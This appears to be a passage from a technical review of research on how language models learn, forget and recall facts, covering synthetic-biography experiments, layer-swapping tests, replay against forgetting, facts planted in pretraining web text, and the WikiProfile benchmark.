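| Both | Failure | Slower learning |

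In the first and third cases, neither longer training nor using ten layers fixed the failure at the lowest diversity. The 682-million-parameter model had similarly failed on bioS single. The filler was newly generated each time, so a model can come to depend on one kind of context without training on the same text twice.

The best level of diversity depended on the number of training steps. After 3,000 steps, intermediate diversity gave the highest accuracy in new templates. High diversity was catching up by 4,000 steps, and by 16,000 it had overcome its slow start. A model trained with too little diversity still recalled the facts in familiar templates, whereas an undertrained model with high diversity did poorly in both familiar and new ones. Researchers can therefore compare the two scores to see whether a model needs more varied text or more training.

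More complex filler also slowed learning of the facts. The models learned where to put a fact before they learned which fact to put there, so anything that delayed the first step, such as longer sequences, also delayed the second. In the biography experiments, models likewise learned to predict the right type of value before they learned the right value for each person.

A model that recalls the facts in every template would also fit the low-diversity training data perfectly. Training can therefore reach either of two solutions with the same training loss, only one of which works in new contexts. Behnia and colleagues reproduced the difference with three facts, three templates and a one-layer model. They do not determine whether variety rules out the bad solutions or only makes the good one easier to find.

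### Swapping layers between models

To find out which part of the model goes wrong, Behnia and colleagues took a model trained on low-diversity data and froze everything except the unembedding layer, the final matrix that turns hidden states into scores for tokens. They retrained this layer on high-diversity data, but the model barely improved. Its last hidden state did not contain the facts in a form that the layer could use in new templates. In the opposite test, they took a model trained on high-diversity data and retrained only the unembedding layer on low-diversity data. The model still learned to recall the facts perfectly in new templates. When they also let the earlier layers continue training on the low-diversity data, performance declined.

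They then trained new models on low-diversity data with some parts taken from a high-diversity model. They copied and froze the embedding and unembedding layers. For attention, they used the same patching method as Zucchet and colleagues. After 10,000 steps, accuracy in new templates was:

| Parts taken from the high-diversity model | Correct facts | Right kind of token in each position |
|---|---|---|
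| None | 47.6% | 54.5% |
| Feed-forward layers | 36.7% | 57.1% |
| Attention patterns | 32.0% | 97.1% |
| Embedding | 5.4% | 99.4% |
| Unembedding | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| Attention patterns and unembedding | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| Embedding and unembedding | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| All three | 96.3% | 99.9% |

With good attention or a good embedding layer, the model learned where to place facts, but not which ones. Recall became accurate only when one of these was combined with the unembedding layer. By 30,000 steps, the unembedding layer alone no longer helped, so its advantage in the table was only a faster start.

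The unembedding layer also accounted for the slow start at high diversity. When the researchers copied this layer from the trained model and kept it frozen in a new model, the new model learned at about the same speed at every diversity level from 0.5 to 0.9.

These swaps do not fully separate better training from borrowed knowledge, because the high-diversity model had learned the same 100 facts. Each fact is a pair of single tokens, so the embedding and unembedding layers could store matching vectors for the two halves and pass part of the answer to the new model. Matching vectors probably don't explain the whole effect, because borrowing the attention patterns and the unembedding layer worked almost as well, even though the new model had to learn its own embeddings. A stronger test would take the layers from a model trained on the same templates but with the facts paired differently.

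### Longer names and texts with several facts

In all these models, one token identifies the subject, so a single vector can hold everything about it. A biography model first has to combine the parts of a full name. It learns to do this early in training, so omitting this step may matter little for explaining the plateau. The omission matters more for the swaps, because a biography model's embedding layer has no vector for a full name and so cannot store a person's employer there.

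A more serious omission is that each training example in the work of Nichani, Xu and Behnia's groups states only one fact, so there are no earlier facts from which to predict the next one. This may explain why Behnia and colleagues found that keeping facts in the same positions made recall easier, whereas a fixed sentence order made it much harder in bioS. A fixed position helps the model locate the fact in a one-fact text, but in a six-sentence biography, a fixed order also lets the model predict the employer from the university and major.

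Vasudeva and colleagues included several attributes in each pretraining sequence, but they chose them in random order and repeated the subject before each one. Shuffling sentences and repeating names also helped most in the 2023 experiments, so this setup covers only the case where extraction is already likely to work. Placing six facts in a fixed order in the *Facts in Stats* sequences would test Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation in a model small enough to analyze.

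The proofs also leave out batch size, the amount of text used for each parameter update. Nichani's group and Xu and Chen both assume that every update uses the whole dataset, so their proofs cannot explain a result from Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), who found in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* that paraphrases helped only at smaller batch sizes. For the same amount of text, replacing some paraphrases with versions that reformulate the underlying concepts improved learning further. This held even when the test sentences were almost identical to those in the original document, so the most useful variety may involve more than new wording.

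## What later training can add or unlock

Most of the experiments so far changed the text a model trains on from the start. But developers often begin with a model that is already trained, and they may want to add facts about people who weren't in its training data, or to make it answer questions about people whose biographies it has already memorized.

### Confident guesses about unseen people

Zucchet and colleagues generated 16,000 people whose biographies never appeared in training, and measured the model's attribute loss on them throughout pretraining.

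For birthplaces, the no-knowledge baseline is 6.7 nats. If a model puts 50% probability on one city for each unfamiliar name and spreads the rest evenly, that city is almost always wrong and the average loss rises to about 7.4 nats. At 99%, it rises to about 11.3. A loss above the baseline therefore means the model is overconfident. Researchers call such confident false answers hallucinations.

The loss on unseen people rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, when the model started to learn facts about the people in its training data. This is probably because every name in the training text has fixed attributes, so the model never has to learn that a name can be unfamiliar. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on. Low confidence could therefore help flag invented answers, but the comparison used group averages, so it is unclear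 how well this would work for one person.

### How new people damage old facts

The researchers took a model trained for 16,000 steps on 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its loss on the original people rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, while it learned almost nothing about the new people. The model forgot more when there were more new people. It began to learn the new people's facts only with longer training.

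The model still predicted some of the old attributes correctly, so it had not forgotten everything. Average loss can reach the baseline when confident mistakes about some people offset correct predictions about others.

The researchers also tried replay, mixing biographies of the old people into the new training data. This reduced the final damage but did not prevent it. The paper says in one place that replay softened the initial collapse and in another that replay left it unchanged.

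Fine-tuning the model on 4,000 new people barely changed the attention patterns that bring facts from a name to the prediction. The researchers also reproduced the collapse in recall of old facts in a network without attention. It had one hidden layer of 256 units and learned to match 8,192 random vectors, standing in for names, to 30 possible values. Adding new pairs quickly damaged the old ones, so a feed-forward layer can produce the effect by itself. The language model's attention layers may also contribute, because stable patterns show only where information comes from, and the weights that determine what attention carries could still have changed.

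A lack of space is unlikely to be the cause. In the simple weight-matrix store analyzed by Nichani and colleagues, interference grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so going from 64,000 to 68,000 people would increase it by only about 3%. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's overconfidence. A confident wrong guess about a new person produces a large error, and correcting it changes weights that the old facts also depend on.

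Another experiment fits this explanation. The researchers pretrained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned about half of the attributes of the other 120,000. Fine-tuning on those less common people raised this to nearly 70%, with no sudden collapse. But the model had already seen these people's names and learned many of their facts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of overconfidence. A more direct test would first train a model to give uncertain predictions for unknown names, then add new people.

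The researchers also split 64,000 people into groups and trained a model on one group after another. New groups became easier to learn as training went on, probably because attention kept improving, until the falling learning rate slowed everything down. The model forgot groups much faster than it learned them, but at very low learning rates it sometimes remembered more about the second-to-last group than the last.

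### Replay and penalties for change

Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to protect the old facts. They pretrained Pythia and Qwen models on 100,000 people with five entries each, then trained them on 20,000 new people.

In their simplified one-layer model, the weights for each token settle at values that depend on how often the token occurs with each answer in the current training text. If the text covers only new people, the old facts have no influence on where training ends up. Replay changes the frequencies themselves. When new text makes up a share α of the data, they become

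(1 − α) × old frequencies + α × new frequencies,

so the old facts still count.

The main alternative is to penalize changes to important parameters. In elastic weight consolidation, the training loss becomes

loss on new text + (k/2) × Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of parameter i before the new training, ωᵢ is its estimated importance and k sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that this slows forgetting without changing the end point.

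As a general statement, that is too strong. Suppose there is one parameter, and the loss on new text is (h/2)(θ − θ_new)². With the penalty, the total is lowest at

θ = (h × θ_new + kω × θ*) / (h + kω),

which lies closer to the old value when kω is large. The argument needs some of the parameters behind a fact to have almost no estimated importance. The penalty then leaves them free to change, and the fact is lost.

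The penalty did fail in practice. Pythia's first-token accuracy on the old people fell to about 9% both without the penalty and at all three strengths tested. The penalty also made new facts harder to learn, cutting the share of new attributes that Pythia predicted in full from 68.5% to between 9.7% and 39.5%. These runs stopped once the model had learned the first tokens of most new attributes, so they do not directly test where training would eventually settle.

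Replay worked much better. The table shows the results for Qwen when replay made up 10% of the training text:

| Replay text | Old people, first token | Old people, full value | New people, full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before adding anyone) | 95.1% | 83.4% | |
| None | 25.2% | 5.1% | 65.2% |
| Text generated by the model | 64.7% | 44.8% | 75.3% |
| Two real entries for half of the old people | 82.8% | 59.7% | 82.0% |
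| One real entry for every old person | 94.2% | 78.1% | 84.2% |

In the fourth row, the replay text covered half of the old people. Even if the model got every first token right for that half, it must have scored about 66% on the other half to average 82.8%. Without any replay, it scored 25.2%. Replaying biographies of some old people therefore protected the facts about others. Much of the forgetting probably comes from changes to weights that all the people share, which fits the explanation based on overconfidence.

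Developers often have no access to a model's original training text, so Wang and colleagues also had the pretrained model write replay text. Their method, STOC, prompts the model with the parts of new biographies that receive the most attention. An earlier method, LAMOL, prompts with special tokens. With 20% replay, Pythia kept 49.8% of first tokens for people it had learned about earlier when using STOC, compared with 20.5% for LAMOL and 16.6% for prompts made of randomly chosen snippets. On Qwen, STOC's lead over LAMOL was only about two points. Generated text can also contain mistakes that the model may then learn, such as giving Gilda C. Buch's subject as "Accounting Sociology".

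Fine-tuning Pythia with rank-128 LoRA preserved less knowledge of the old people than fine-tuning all the parameters did, in all 12 combinations of replay method and amount that the researchers tried. This slightly weakens the 2023 argument that forgetting could not explain the failed question test because LoRA should cause less forgetting. However, the 2023 models were learning answers to questions rather than facts about new people.

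Replay looks more effective here than in the work of Zucchet and colleagues. The studies used different models, learning rates and amounts of replay. The accuracies in the table also come from the end of training, when the model may already have recovered from an early collapse.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar benefit outside biographies. They trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal text, then tested them on the non-legal questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Without replay, both models scored 22% to 24%, no better than guessing. With STOC, they scored 40% and 42%.

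### Unlocking facts learned by rote

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that fine-tuning cannot make facts extractable if the model memorized them without augmentation. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, using eight pretrained models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers used GPT-4 to invent names and paired them with answers, creating 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. In the first phase, they trained the model for 20 passes on lines like "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a new, meaningless token unique to each relation. In the second phase, they fine-tuned the model on 50 of the facts for each relation in ordinary language, for example with the question "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" They tested it on the other 50 facts, using ten wordings that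 it had not trained on.

Accuracy for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was 36% after the first phase and 76% after a single pass of fine-tuning. In the book-author set, fine-tuning on one fact for eight passes was enough to reach 76%. More rote learning in the first phase also helped. Accuracy was 35%, 89% and 98% after 3, 6 and 10 passes, respectively, each followed by the same fine-tuning on 50 authors.

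The marking was generous, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. In one set of runs, the fine-tuned model produced the right answer 97% of the time when it received only the name, presumably by reciting the memorized line. Some of the rise from 36% to 76% may therefore reflect recitation. A stricter test asked which of 100 possible answers the model considered most likely:

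| Text given to the model | After rote learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Name and [X] | 92% | 92% |
| Name in the wording used for fine-tuning | 70% | 90% |
| Name in a new wording | 35% | 57% |
| Name alone | 38% | 46% |
| Name followed by small talk | 17% | 21% |

The improvement with new wordings is smaller on this test but still large, since guessing would score 1%.

Wu and colleagues think that fine-tuning gives [X] a meaning. After fine-tuning, the hidden state following a name and [X] was more similar to the hidden state following a question about the same relation, with the similarity rising from 0.58 to 0.71. For unrelated text, it stayed at 0.50. The new meaning can also be false. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on claims that some of the mothers abused their children, and it extended the accusation to other memorized pairs while still naming the mothers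 correctly.

Adding these facts left the model's unrelated knowledge intact, but knowledge collapsed in the biography models. The new facts numbered only 500 and differed in kind from the unrelated knowledge, while old and new biographies contain the same kinds of facts.

### Whether earlier pretraining explains the difference

Prior language ability is not sufficient to explain the different results, although all eight models could already use English and most of the 2023 models had trained only on biographies. When Wu and colleagues left out [X] and trained the same Qwen model on bare pairs such as "Gene Finley Cody Ross", fine-tuning did not help it answer questions in new wordings. Pretrained Llama also answered most questions about held-out people incorrectly after Zhang and colleagues' two-stage training.

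It may not be necessary either. In the simplified experiments of Xu and Chen and of Vasudeva and colleagues, models that started from random parameters also learned to give facts in a new format after fine-tuning on other subjects.

Wu and colleagues did not train any model from random parameters, so their results can't settle the matter. The model's knowledge of English probably explains why a single example was enough and why the benefit extended to new wordings. After fine-tuning in English, the model could also answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, but it failed when the researchers translated the names too.

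The difference in training text is probably more important. Each rote-learned line contains one fact, preceded only by the name and the marker, so the model has to use the name to predict the answer. In bioS single, it could rely on the earlier facts instead.

Before any fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues' model could already pick the right answer 70% of the time in the wording later used for fine-tuning, so they never created the failure that their result seems to overturn. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a pretrained model and a randomly initialized copy separately on each kind of text, one-fact lines and six-fact biographies in a fixed order, and then fine-tune all four versions on the same questions.

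### Facts that a model can state but not combine

A model may state a fact when asked directly but still fail to use it in a longer chain of reasoning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied this in six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on biomedical and academic facts. Before this training, the models could recall at most about 6% of the facts.

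In one example, the model learns that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question is which drug targets genes expressed in embryos. After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97% to almost 100% of the individual facts but answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions correctly.

The researchers then tested whether the models had the necessary information in the wrong layers:

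1. They ran the model on the two-step question and saved its hidden states at the words for the starting item, such as "embryo", in every layer.
2. They ran the same question again, but replaced the hidden states for those words in one layer with those from another.
3. They let the model finish its calculation and checked the answer.

With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. Copying hidden states from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best. The copied states came from the model's own processing of the question, so the model must already have had useful information that it was not using.

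These scores are an upper limit because the researchers knew the answers when they chose the layers. Copying hidden states from an unrelated fact also helped a little. For the three Qwen models on biomedical questions, it raised accuracy from 8–12% to 15–19%, compared with 44–54% for the right fact. Part of the gain from the right fact could also come from extra computation, because a state copied from a late layer back to a middle one passes through some layers twice. Extra computation cannot explain why copying from early layers helped, since those states skip layers.

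Once the model can answer its training questions, its loss is close to zero, so further training does little to make the facts available elsewhere. To counter this, Dai and colleagues added a second loss that pulls the starting item's hidden state in the middle layer toward its hidden state in a later layer. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions for two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% in relative terms for two Llama models, without reducing recall of the individual facts.

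Dai and colleagues' models could answer direct questions, so this failure differs from the one in 2023. The results still show that fine-tuning can leave a model able to retrieve a fact for one kind of question but not another.

### Which version of the 2023 claim survives

Fine-tuning can make facts usable even when a model memorized them without augmentation. Wu and colleagues' models memorized each fact from a single unchanging line, and fine-tuning on other facts made most of the memorized ones usable.

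If a model has memorized facts from only one text per person, with the facts always in the same order, training it to answer questions directly about some of the people still leaves it unable to answer most questions about the others. This failure was almost complete in the 2023 models and milder in pretrained Llama.

None of these experiments tested whether more varied biographies could still fix such a model. Researchers could test this by taking a model trained on bioS single and continuing to train it on reworded and shuffled entries about the same 100,000 people. Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with less common people gives some reason to think this would work, because further training on familiar names added facts without a sudden collapse in performance.

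## Tests in ordinary text

In most of the biography experiments, a model trains on little besides biographies, and each fact appears hundreds of times. In ordinary pretraining, a fact may appear only a few times among hundreds of billions of tokens about other things. Researchers have tested the biography findings under these ordinary conditions by planting invented facts in web text and by rewriting real documents before training on them.

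### How ordinary text differs

| | Invented biographies | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Mostly independent | Correlated, so a nationality hints at a name and a birthplace |
| Frequency | Usually equal for everyone | Very uneven |
| Wording | Set by the experimenters | Many wordings for famous people, perhaps one for obscure people |
| Exposures | Usually hundreds or thousands | Few for most facts |
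| Other content | Usually none | Nearly all of the training text |

The last difference is very large. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* notes that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the pretraining text of OLMo 2, a recent open model.

Some of these differences can help the model. Correlated attributes make correct guesses more likely, and frequently mentioned people can help a model learn about others, as the celebrity experiment showed. But an obscure person with a single web page is like someone in bioS single whose biography isn't repeated 540 times, so the model may not even memorize the page.

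### Ten exposures in the middle of pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added new facts to the training data of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They resumed pretraining on the original data from checkpoints saved after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Every 100 steps, they replaced a little of this data with passages GPT-4 had written about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times verbatim, some ten times paraphrased, and some only once. Each step used 2,048 sequences, so the model trained on about 200,000 sequences between exposures.

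The researchers tested each passage with 15 sentences that the model had to complete. Five came from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required combining several of its statements. After each exposure to the passage, the probability of the correct completion jumped, then gradually fell. The gain was largest for the sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that required combining statements.

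The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. Copies saved after 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining showed no clear difference in how fast they learned new facts.

The OLMo models did not go through a long plateau before learning began, probably because they had already learned to direct attention to names. But the earliest copy of the smaller model learned erratically, and Chang and colleagues suggest that small models may need more pretraining before they can acquire facts steadily.

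To measure forgetting, the researchers calculated the share of the total gain that remained t steps after its last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before),

where ℓ is the log probability of the correct completion and ℓ_before is its value before the first exposure. This share fell in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁).

The model therefore forgets as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. A larger a means faster forgetting:

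| Test sentences | Passage wording | a at 170B tokens | a at 500B | a at 1.5T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Same | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Copied | Varied | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased | Same | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | Varied | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Combined | Same | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Combined | Varied | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that varied wording slows forgetting. This holds for the two earlier copies, but in the last copy, varied wording made no difference for paraphrased sentences and sped up forgetting of the combined ones.

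The gains fit the biography findings even less well. Repeating a passage in the same words raised the probability of paraphrased sentences more than varying the words did. But forgetting was faster after exact repetition, and by step 2,000 the two methods ended at about the same level. In the 2023 experiments, varied biographies did far better than repeated ones at the same total exposure.

One possible reason is that the test was easier. A paraphrased sentence about Mars still mentioned its sub-planets and its political transformation, so the model did not have to recall the answer from a name alone. The researchers also never asked the models questions. Another possible reason is that ten exposures are too few for a model to come to depend on one exact wording.

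Forgetting could also explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. If a fact reappears only after R has fallen to zero, the gains from each exposure never accumulate, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues estimated when R reaches zero by extending the fitted lines, but they did not test the estimate by spacing the exposures further apart. The estimate also depends on batch size. When they cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure helped more, but the estimated number of tokens until complete forgetting fell by a factor of dozens.

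### Biographies among 500 billion tokens

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, came closer to the original experiment by planting biographies in web text. They trained Llama-style models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each model, they trained a matching one without the planted text. The planted text, which also included book passages and test questions, made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

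The researchers built the biographies by filling a template with values from YAGO, a public database of facts. Each biography had nine attributes, including a birthday, a nationality and a long random identifier. The researchers chose names to suit the nationalities, so some attributes were correlated. They randomly chose how many times each biography appeared, from 0 to 256, and could use the people who never appeared to measure how well the models guessed.

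To find out where Dora Sloan studied, for example, they gave the model one of three prompts:

- everything that came before the university in her biography
- her name and nationality, followed by "Dora is an alumni of"
- only "Dora Sloan is an alumni of"

When given the most information, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right almost every time after just 16 copies of a biography. Its accuracy dropped considerably when it was given only the name. The same happened with real court cases from the European Court of Human Rights. So a large model trained mostly on web text can also memorize a fact that it struggles to recall from a name.

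The researchers trained other models on different paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. For people whose biographies appeared many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies when given only the name. The number of exposures was the same, so this supports the 2023 claim about variety. The prompts also used the template's wording, which should have favored the model trained on exact copies.

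However, the prompts were unfinished statements. Wei and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on questions, so they did not test whether the facts were extractable in the 2023 sense.

They also found that models forget facts that stop appearing in the training data. When planted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, 1-billion-parameter models had lost it by the end. They memorized more of it when it appeared only in the last quarter than when it was spread throughout training. Most biography experiments keep every fact in the data until training ends, so they cannot detect this loss.

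Spreading the same number of copies among 500 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion also reduced memorization on nearly every test. In the larger set, the copies were further apart and made up a smaller share of the text, so this comparison cannot show which change mattered more.

### Competition with web text

The planted biographies in Hubble took up little of the models' capacity. With smaller models and far more people, biographies and web text compete for capacity. *Data Mixing* trained models with 410 million parameters on a mix of web pages and biographies of 1.28 million people. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, then reached about 80% when they made up 40%. When they made up 20%, accuracy was still near zero after about 200 exposures to each person.

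The wording and sentence order changed each time a person appeared, so lack of variety cannot explain this failure. The paper explains it by comparing how much the model's average loss falls when it stores one more bit about a person with how much it falls when it stores one more bit about web text.

Let r be the biographies' share of the training text and p the probability that a given fact comes up in an example from them. Storing one bit of that fact reduces the average loss by r × p. Suppose the loss on web text falls with the model's capacity M as A × M^(−α), plus a constant. Storing one more bit about web text then reduces the average loss by

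(1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1).

A model with limited capacity should store the biographies only if r × p is larger than this. For a small r, the frequency a fact needs, f = r × p, is therefore proportional to

1 / M^(1+α).

To test this, the researchers divided 10,000 people into 100 groups, varied how often each group's biographies appeared, and mixed the biographies with web text. They estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and measured an exponent of 1.152. With the measured exponent, doubling a model's size reduces the necessary frequency by a factor of about 2.2.

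The theory assumes training makes the best use of the available capacity, so it does not predict how long learning takes. When the biographies' share was small, the number of steps that 70-million-parameter models needed to reach 40% accuracy grew much faster than the inverse of that share. So a fact just above the threshold could take too long to learn in practice.

The researchers found a similar trend with real facts in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families. Larger models could answer questions about subjects with fewer Wikipedia page views, a rough stand-in for frequency.

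They also continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture of ordinary text and Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each biography. When biographies made up 10% of the mixture, the model learned slowly despite the paraphrases. Randomly removing half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts it learned.

Another method added short lines containing only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the biographies' total share at 10%. When these lines had 30% as many tokens as the original biographies, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many facts. Part of the gain may come from position rather than frequency, because the short lines put the birth date directly after the name, which also helped in the biography experiments.

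Varied wording therefore helps little if a fact appears too rarely for the model to store it. A real training set is unlikely to have one sharp threshold for how often a fact must appear, because some kinds of facts are harder to learn than others.

### Rewriting real documents

Allen-Zhu and Li recommended rewriting important documents before pretraining. To show that any gain comes from variety, a study has to compare training on the rewritten text with equally long training on the original documents or on simple paraphrases.

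Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, made both comparisons. They continued training OLMo-3 with 7 billion parameters and another model with 32 billion on English Wikipedia in different forms:

| Training text | PopQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 7B | PopQA, 32B | SimpleQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.1% | 3.6% | 29.2% | 5.9% |
| Original articles | 25.2% | 3.9% | 32.0% | 7.0% |
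| Rewrites in four styles (WRAP) | 25.7% | 4.0% | 32.5% | 7.1% |
| Rewrites using five prompts (Nemotron-CC) | 26.4% | 4.0% | 33.0% | 6.8% |
| Text written around single facts (AFCS) | 29.8% | 5.6% | 37.2% | 9.1% |

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, each with one checkable answer. Each model received five example questions with answers but no documents to consult.

Training on whole passages rewritten in the four WRAP styles gave barely better results than training on the original articles. On two other question sets, the 7-billion-parameter model did better with the originals. All the rewritten versions used 20 billion training tokens, but Wang and colleagues do not give the number for the original articles alongside these results, so the comparison with the originals is less certain.

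Variety may still help with real facts despite the small gain. Web text may already have stated many of them in other wordings, and rewriting can also leave facts out. In an automatic check, the WRAP text contained only 73% of the facts sampled from the articles, while the AFCS text contained 85%. AFCS extracts individual facts from each article, including its lists and tables, then has a language model write summaries, rewrites, continuations or questions for the facts it selects.

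Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of variety with a smaller comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model. They trained two versions on the same facts and the same number of tokens. One had several questions per fact, and the other had a single question per fact, repeated more often. Accuracy on PopQA was 27.0% with several questions and 25.7% with one. Keeping several questions per fact but removing half of the facts lowered it to 24.8%, so covering more facts helped more than adding questions.

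Rewriting helped most with obscure subjects. Among PopQA subjects with 100 to 1,000 monthly page views, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.6% with AFCS. For subjects with more than 10,000, it fell from 50.6% to 49.9%. One would expect this if web text already mentions famous subjects often enough and in enough different wordings.

EntiGraph, a method from 2024, generates varied text by describing how pairs and triples of entities in a document relate to each other. In the AFCS study, an adapted version scored 23.5% on PopQA, below WRAP's 25.7% with the same training budget. More varied text is therefore not always better, although the developers of a competing method ran this test.

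Active Reading, a method from 2025, has a model propose its own ways to study a document, such as paraphrasing it, testing itself or drawing analogies. According to *It's All Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a trillion tokens of material produced this way did better on factual questions than much larger models. The larger models had not trained for as long on the original documents, so the comparison cannot show whether the improvement came from the variety of the material or its volume.

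*It's All Training* introduced SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens generated from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. To control for repetition, the researchers trained two 600-million-parameter models with the same amount of computation, one on SYNTH and the other on about 17 passes over English Wikipedia. The Wikipedia model was also briefly fine-tuned on conversations and exam questions, but the SYNTH model still led by at least 16 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 11 on open-ended ones.

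Variety is only one possible reason for this lead. SYNTH covers a selection of articles and also contains arithmetic, reasoning and many answered questions. The reasoning probably contributed little to factual recall, since removing it from the data barely changed recall. But the experiment had no control that used simple paraphrases, so the effect of varied wording cannot be separated from that of training on questions.

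SYNTH may also reduce the kind of overconfidence that the biography models showed about unfamiliar people. In about 20% of its examples, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express uncertainty. When the researchers asked their largest model about subjects outside its source articles, it declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects it had trained on. A similar web-trained model declined 7% of the time on the outside subjects, but it had probably read about many of them. There was no version of SYNTH without the examples of refusal, correction and uncertainty, so their effect remains unproven.

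### Which findings carry over

| Biography finding | Status in ordinary text |
|---|---|
| A model can recall a fact from the preceding text but not from the name | Confirmed for planted biographies, though the failure may be less complete |
| Varied wording improves recall at equal exposure | Confirmed for planted biographies with many copies, but changed for ten exposures and for rewritten Wikipedia articles, where it helped little or not at all |
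| Training on varied text about a person makes the facts usable | Changed, because the facts must also appear often enough, and models forget them if they stop appearing |
| Models go through a plateau before learning facts | Changed for pretrained models, which start learning new facts at once |
| Models are overconfident about unfamiliar people | Possibly changed when training includes examples of uncertainty |
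| Changing the sentence order helps more than changing the wording | Untested in ordinary pretraining |
| Varied text about celebrities makes facts about others extractable | Untested in ordinary pretraining |
| Question fine-tuning on some people fails to make facts about others extractable | Untested for facts planted during pretraining |

Another limitation of the rewriting studies is that a wrong answer on question sets such as PopQA does not show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to recall it.

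Researchers could run the last test in the table without new pretraining, because the Hubble models and their planted biographies are public. They could give the 2023 question test to the models trained on exact copies and to those trained on paraphrases. Because Hubble randomized the number of copies, the results would also show how many times a fact must appear in web text before a model can use it to answer a question.

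## Facts that large models store but fail to recall

Outside researchers can't plant facts in the training data of the largest commercial models or read the models' hidden states, but they can compare a model's completions of a text with its answers to questions about that text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this with facts from Wikipedia. They call a fact encoded if the model can produce it in a context like the training text, and recalled if the model can also answer questions about it without that context.

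The strongest models had encoded more than 95% of the facts tested, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

### How WikiProfile sorts facts

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the facts, looking for answers that were hard to guess from the preceding text and had no correct alternative. It then wrote the questions and used web search to discard ambiguous ones. The researchers also read the 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them as faulty. In a sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found only three errors, so bad questions probably explain few of the failures.

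One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Six tests determine how a model handles it:

1. **Completion:** the model continues the article's opening, which breaks off at "along with bassist".
2. **Question in context:** the model reads almost the same text, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name.
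3. **Direct question:** the model has to name the bassist without seeing the article. The question keeps much of the article's wording.
4. **Direct question, reworded:** the same question in conversational English.
5. **Reversed question:** the model has to name the band that Paterson formed.
6. **Reversed question, reworded:** the same question in conversational English.

The model answers each one eight times, and Gemini-2.5-Pro marks the answers. The score is

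correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out answers that are too vague or don't address the question. A model passes a test if its score is above 0.5. It has encoded the fact if it passes test 1 or test 2, and it knows the fact if it passes all of tests 3 to 6.

Suppose a model completes the article correctly seven times out of eight and names Paterson in six of its answers to each direct question, but names the band in only two of its answers to each reversed question. It has encoded the fact but can't recall it directly. The researchers then repeat tests 3 to 6 with reasoning, which means that the model writes out intermediate text before its answer. If it now passes all four, the fact moves to another category:

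| | Knows without reasoning | Knows only with reasoning | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoded** | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
| **Not encoded** | Under 0.5% of cases, ignored | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |

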